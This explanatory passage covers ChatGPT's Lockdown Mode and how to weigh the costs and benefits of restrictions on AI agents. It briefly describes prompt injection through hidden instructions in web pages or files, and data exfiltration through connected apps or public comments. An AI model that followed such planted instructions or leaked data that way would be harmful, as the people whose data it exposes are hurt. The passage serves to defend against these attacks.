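| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Agent mode and deep research | Off |
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, but the user can still upload files |
| Images from the web | Off, but ChatGPT can still generate images |
| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access, and no changes that conflict with the setting's protections |
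| Connected apps, managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

The setting mainly removes one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, the ability to send information out. For example, ChatGPT can read stored copies of web pages without contacting a server that an attacker controls. Hidden instructions in a page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort its answer. OpenAI warns that data might still leak through apps that remain connected or through new techniques.

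Lockdown Mode would remove most of the access that distinguishes the full-access email assistant on a personal account from the paste-only version. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. The expected-loss comparison explains why OpenAI doesn't recommend the mode to everyone. An executive discussing a merger and a student planning a holiday may save the same time by using agent mode, but attackers have more reason to target the executive, who would lose far more from a leak.

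A personal user can also turn the setting off for a single chat. Someone could leave it on by default and turn it off for a restaurant search, so that they lose features mainly during sensitive work. But an impatient user could also turn it off when they most need the protection. In managed workspaces, administrators can make finer choices. OpenAI advises them not to let an app make changes that an outsider might be able to see, since an attacker could read stolen data from something as ordinary as a public comment.

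Since February, OpenAI has put an "Elevated Risk" label on some features, including internet access in Codex. The label explains the risk but leaves the feature available, so it protects only users who read and act on it.

### How to judge a restriction

Surapani and colleagues propose four measures: attacks prevented, wrong denials, burden on users and delay. A restriction can look excellent on any one of them, so an organisation needs to weigh them together.

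One way to weigh a check's benefits against its costs is to express both in money per task. Suppose an AI agent that pays invoices saves $10 per payment, and a check on it prevents 80% of the expected loss. The check wrongly blocks 4% of payments, and losing the $10 saving on those costs an average of $0.40 per task. It also takes 30 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour, or $0.50, and the delay costs another $1. The check therefore costs $1.90 per task, whatever the agent is paying for.

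| Expected loss without the check | Loss prevented | Cost of the check | Net benefit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.40 | $1.90 | −$1.50 |
| $5 | $4 | $1.90 | +$2.10 |
| $50 | $40 | $1.90 | +$38.10 |

With these invented numbers, the same check costs more than it saves on small payments and saves much more than it costs on large ones. A company would do better to check only payments above a certain amount than to check all of them or none. The calculation has the same weaknesses as the expected loss, but three of the four measures are much easier to obtain than the chance of a rare disaster. A company can count wrong denials and time its staff within a few weeks.

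The four measures leave out work that staff move to unapproved tools. They also leave out the effect of combined permissions. Surapani and colleagues list limiting combined access as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents, and Microsoft recommends software that analyses an agent's permissions together.
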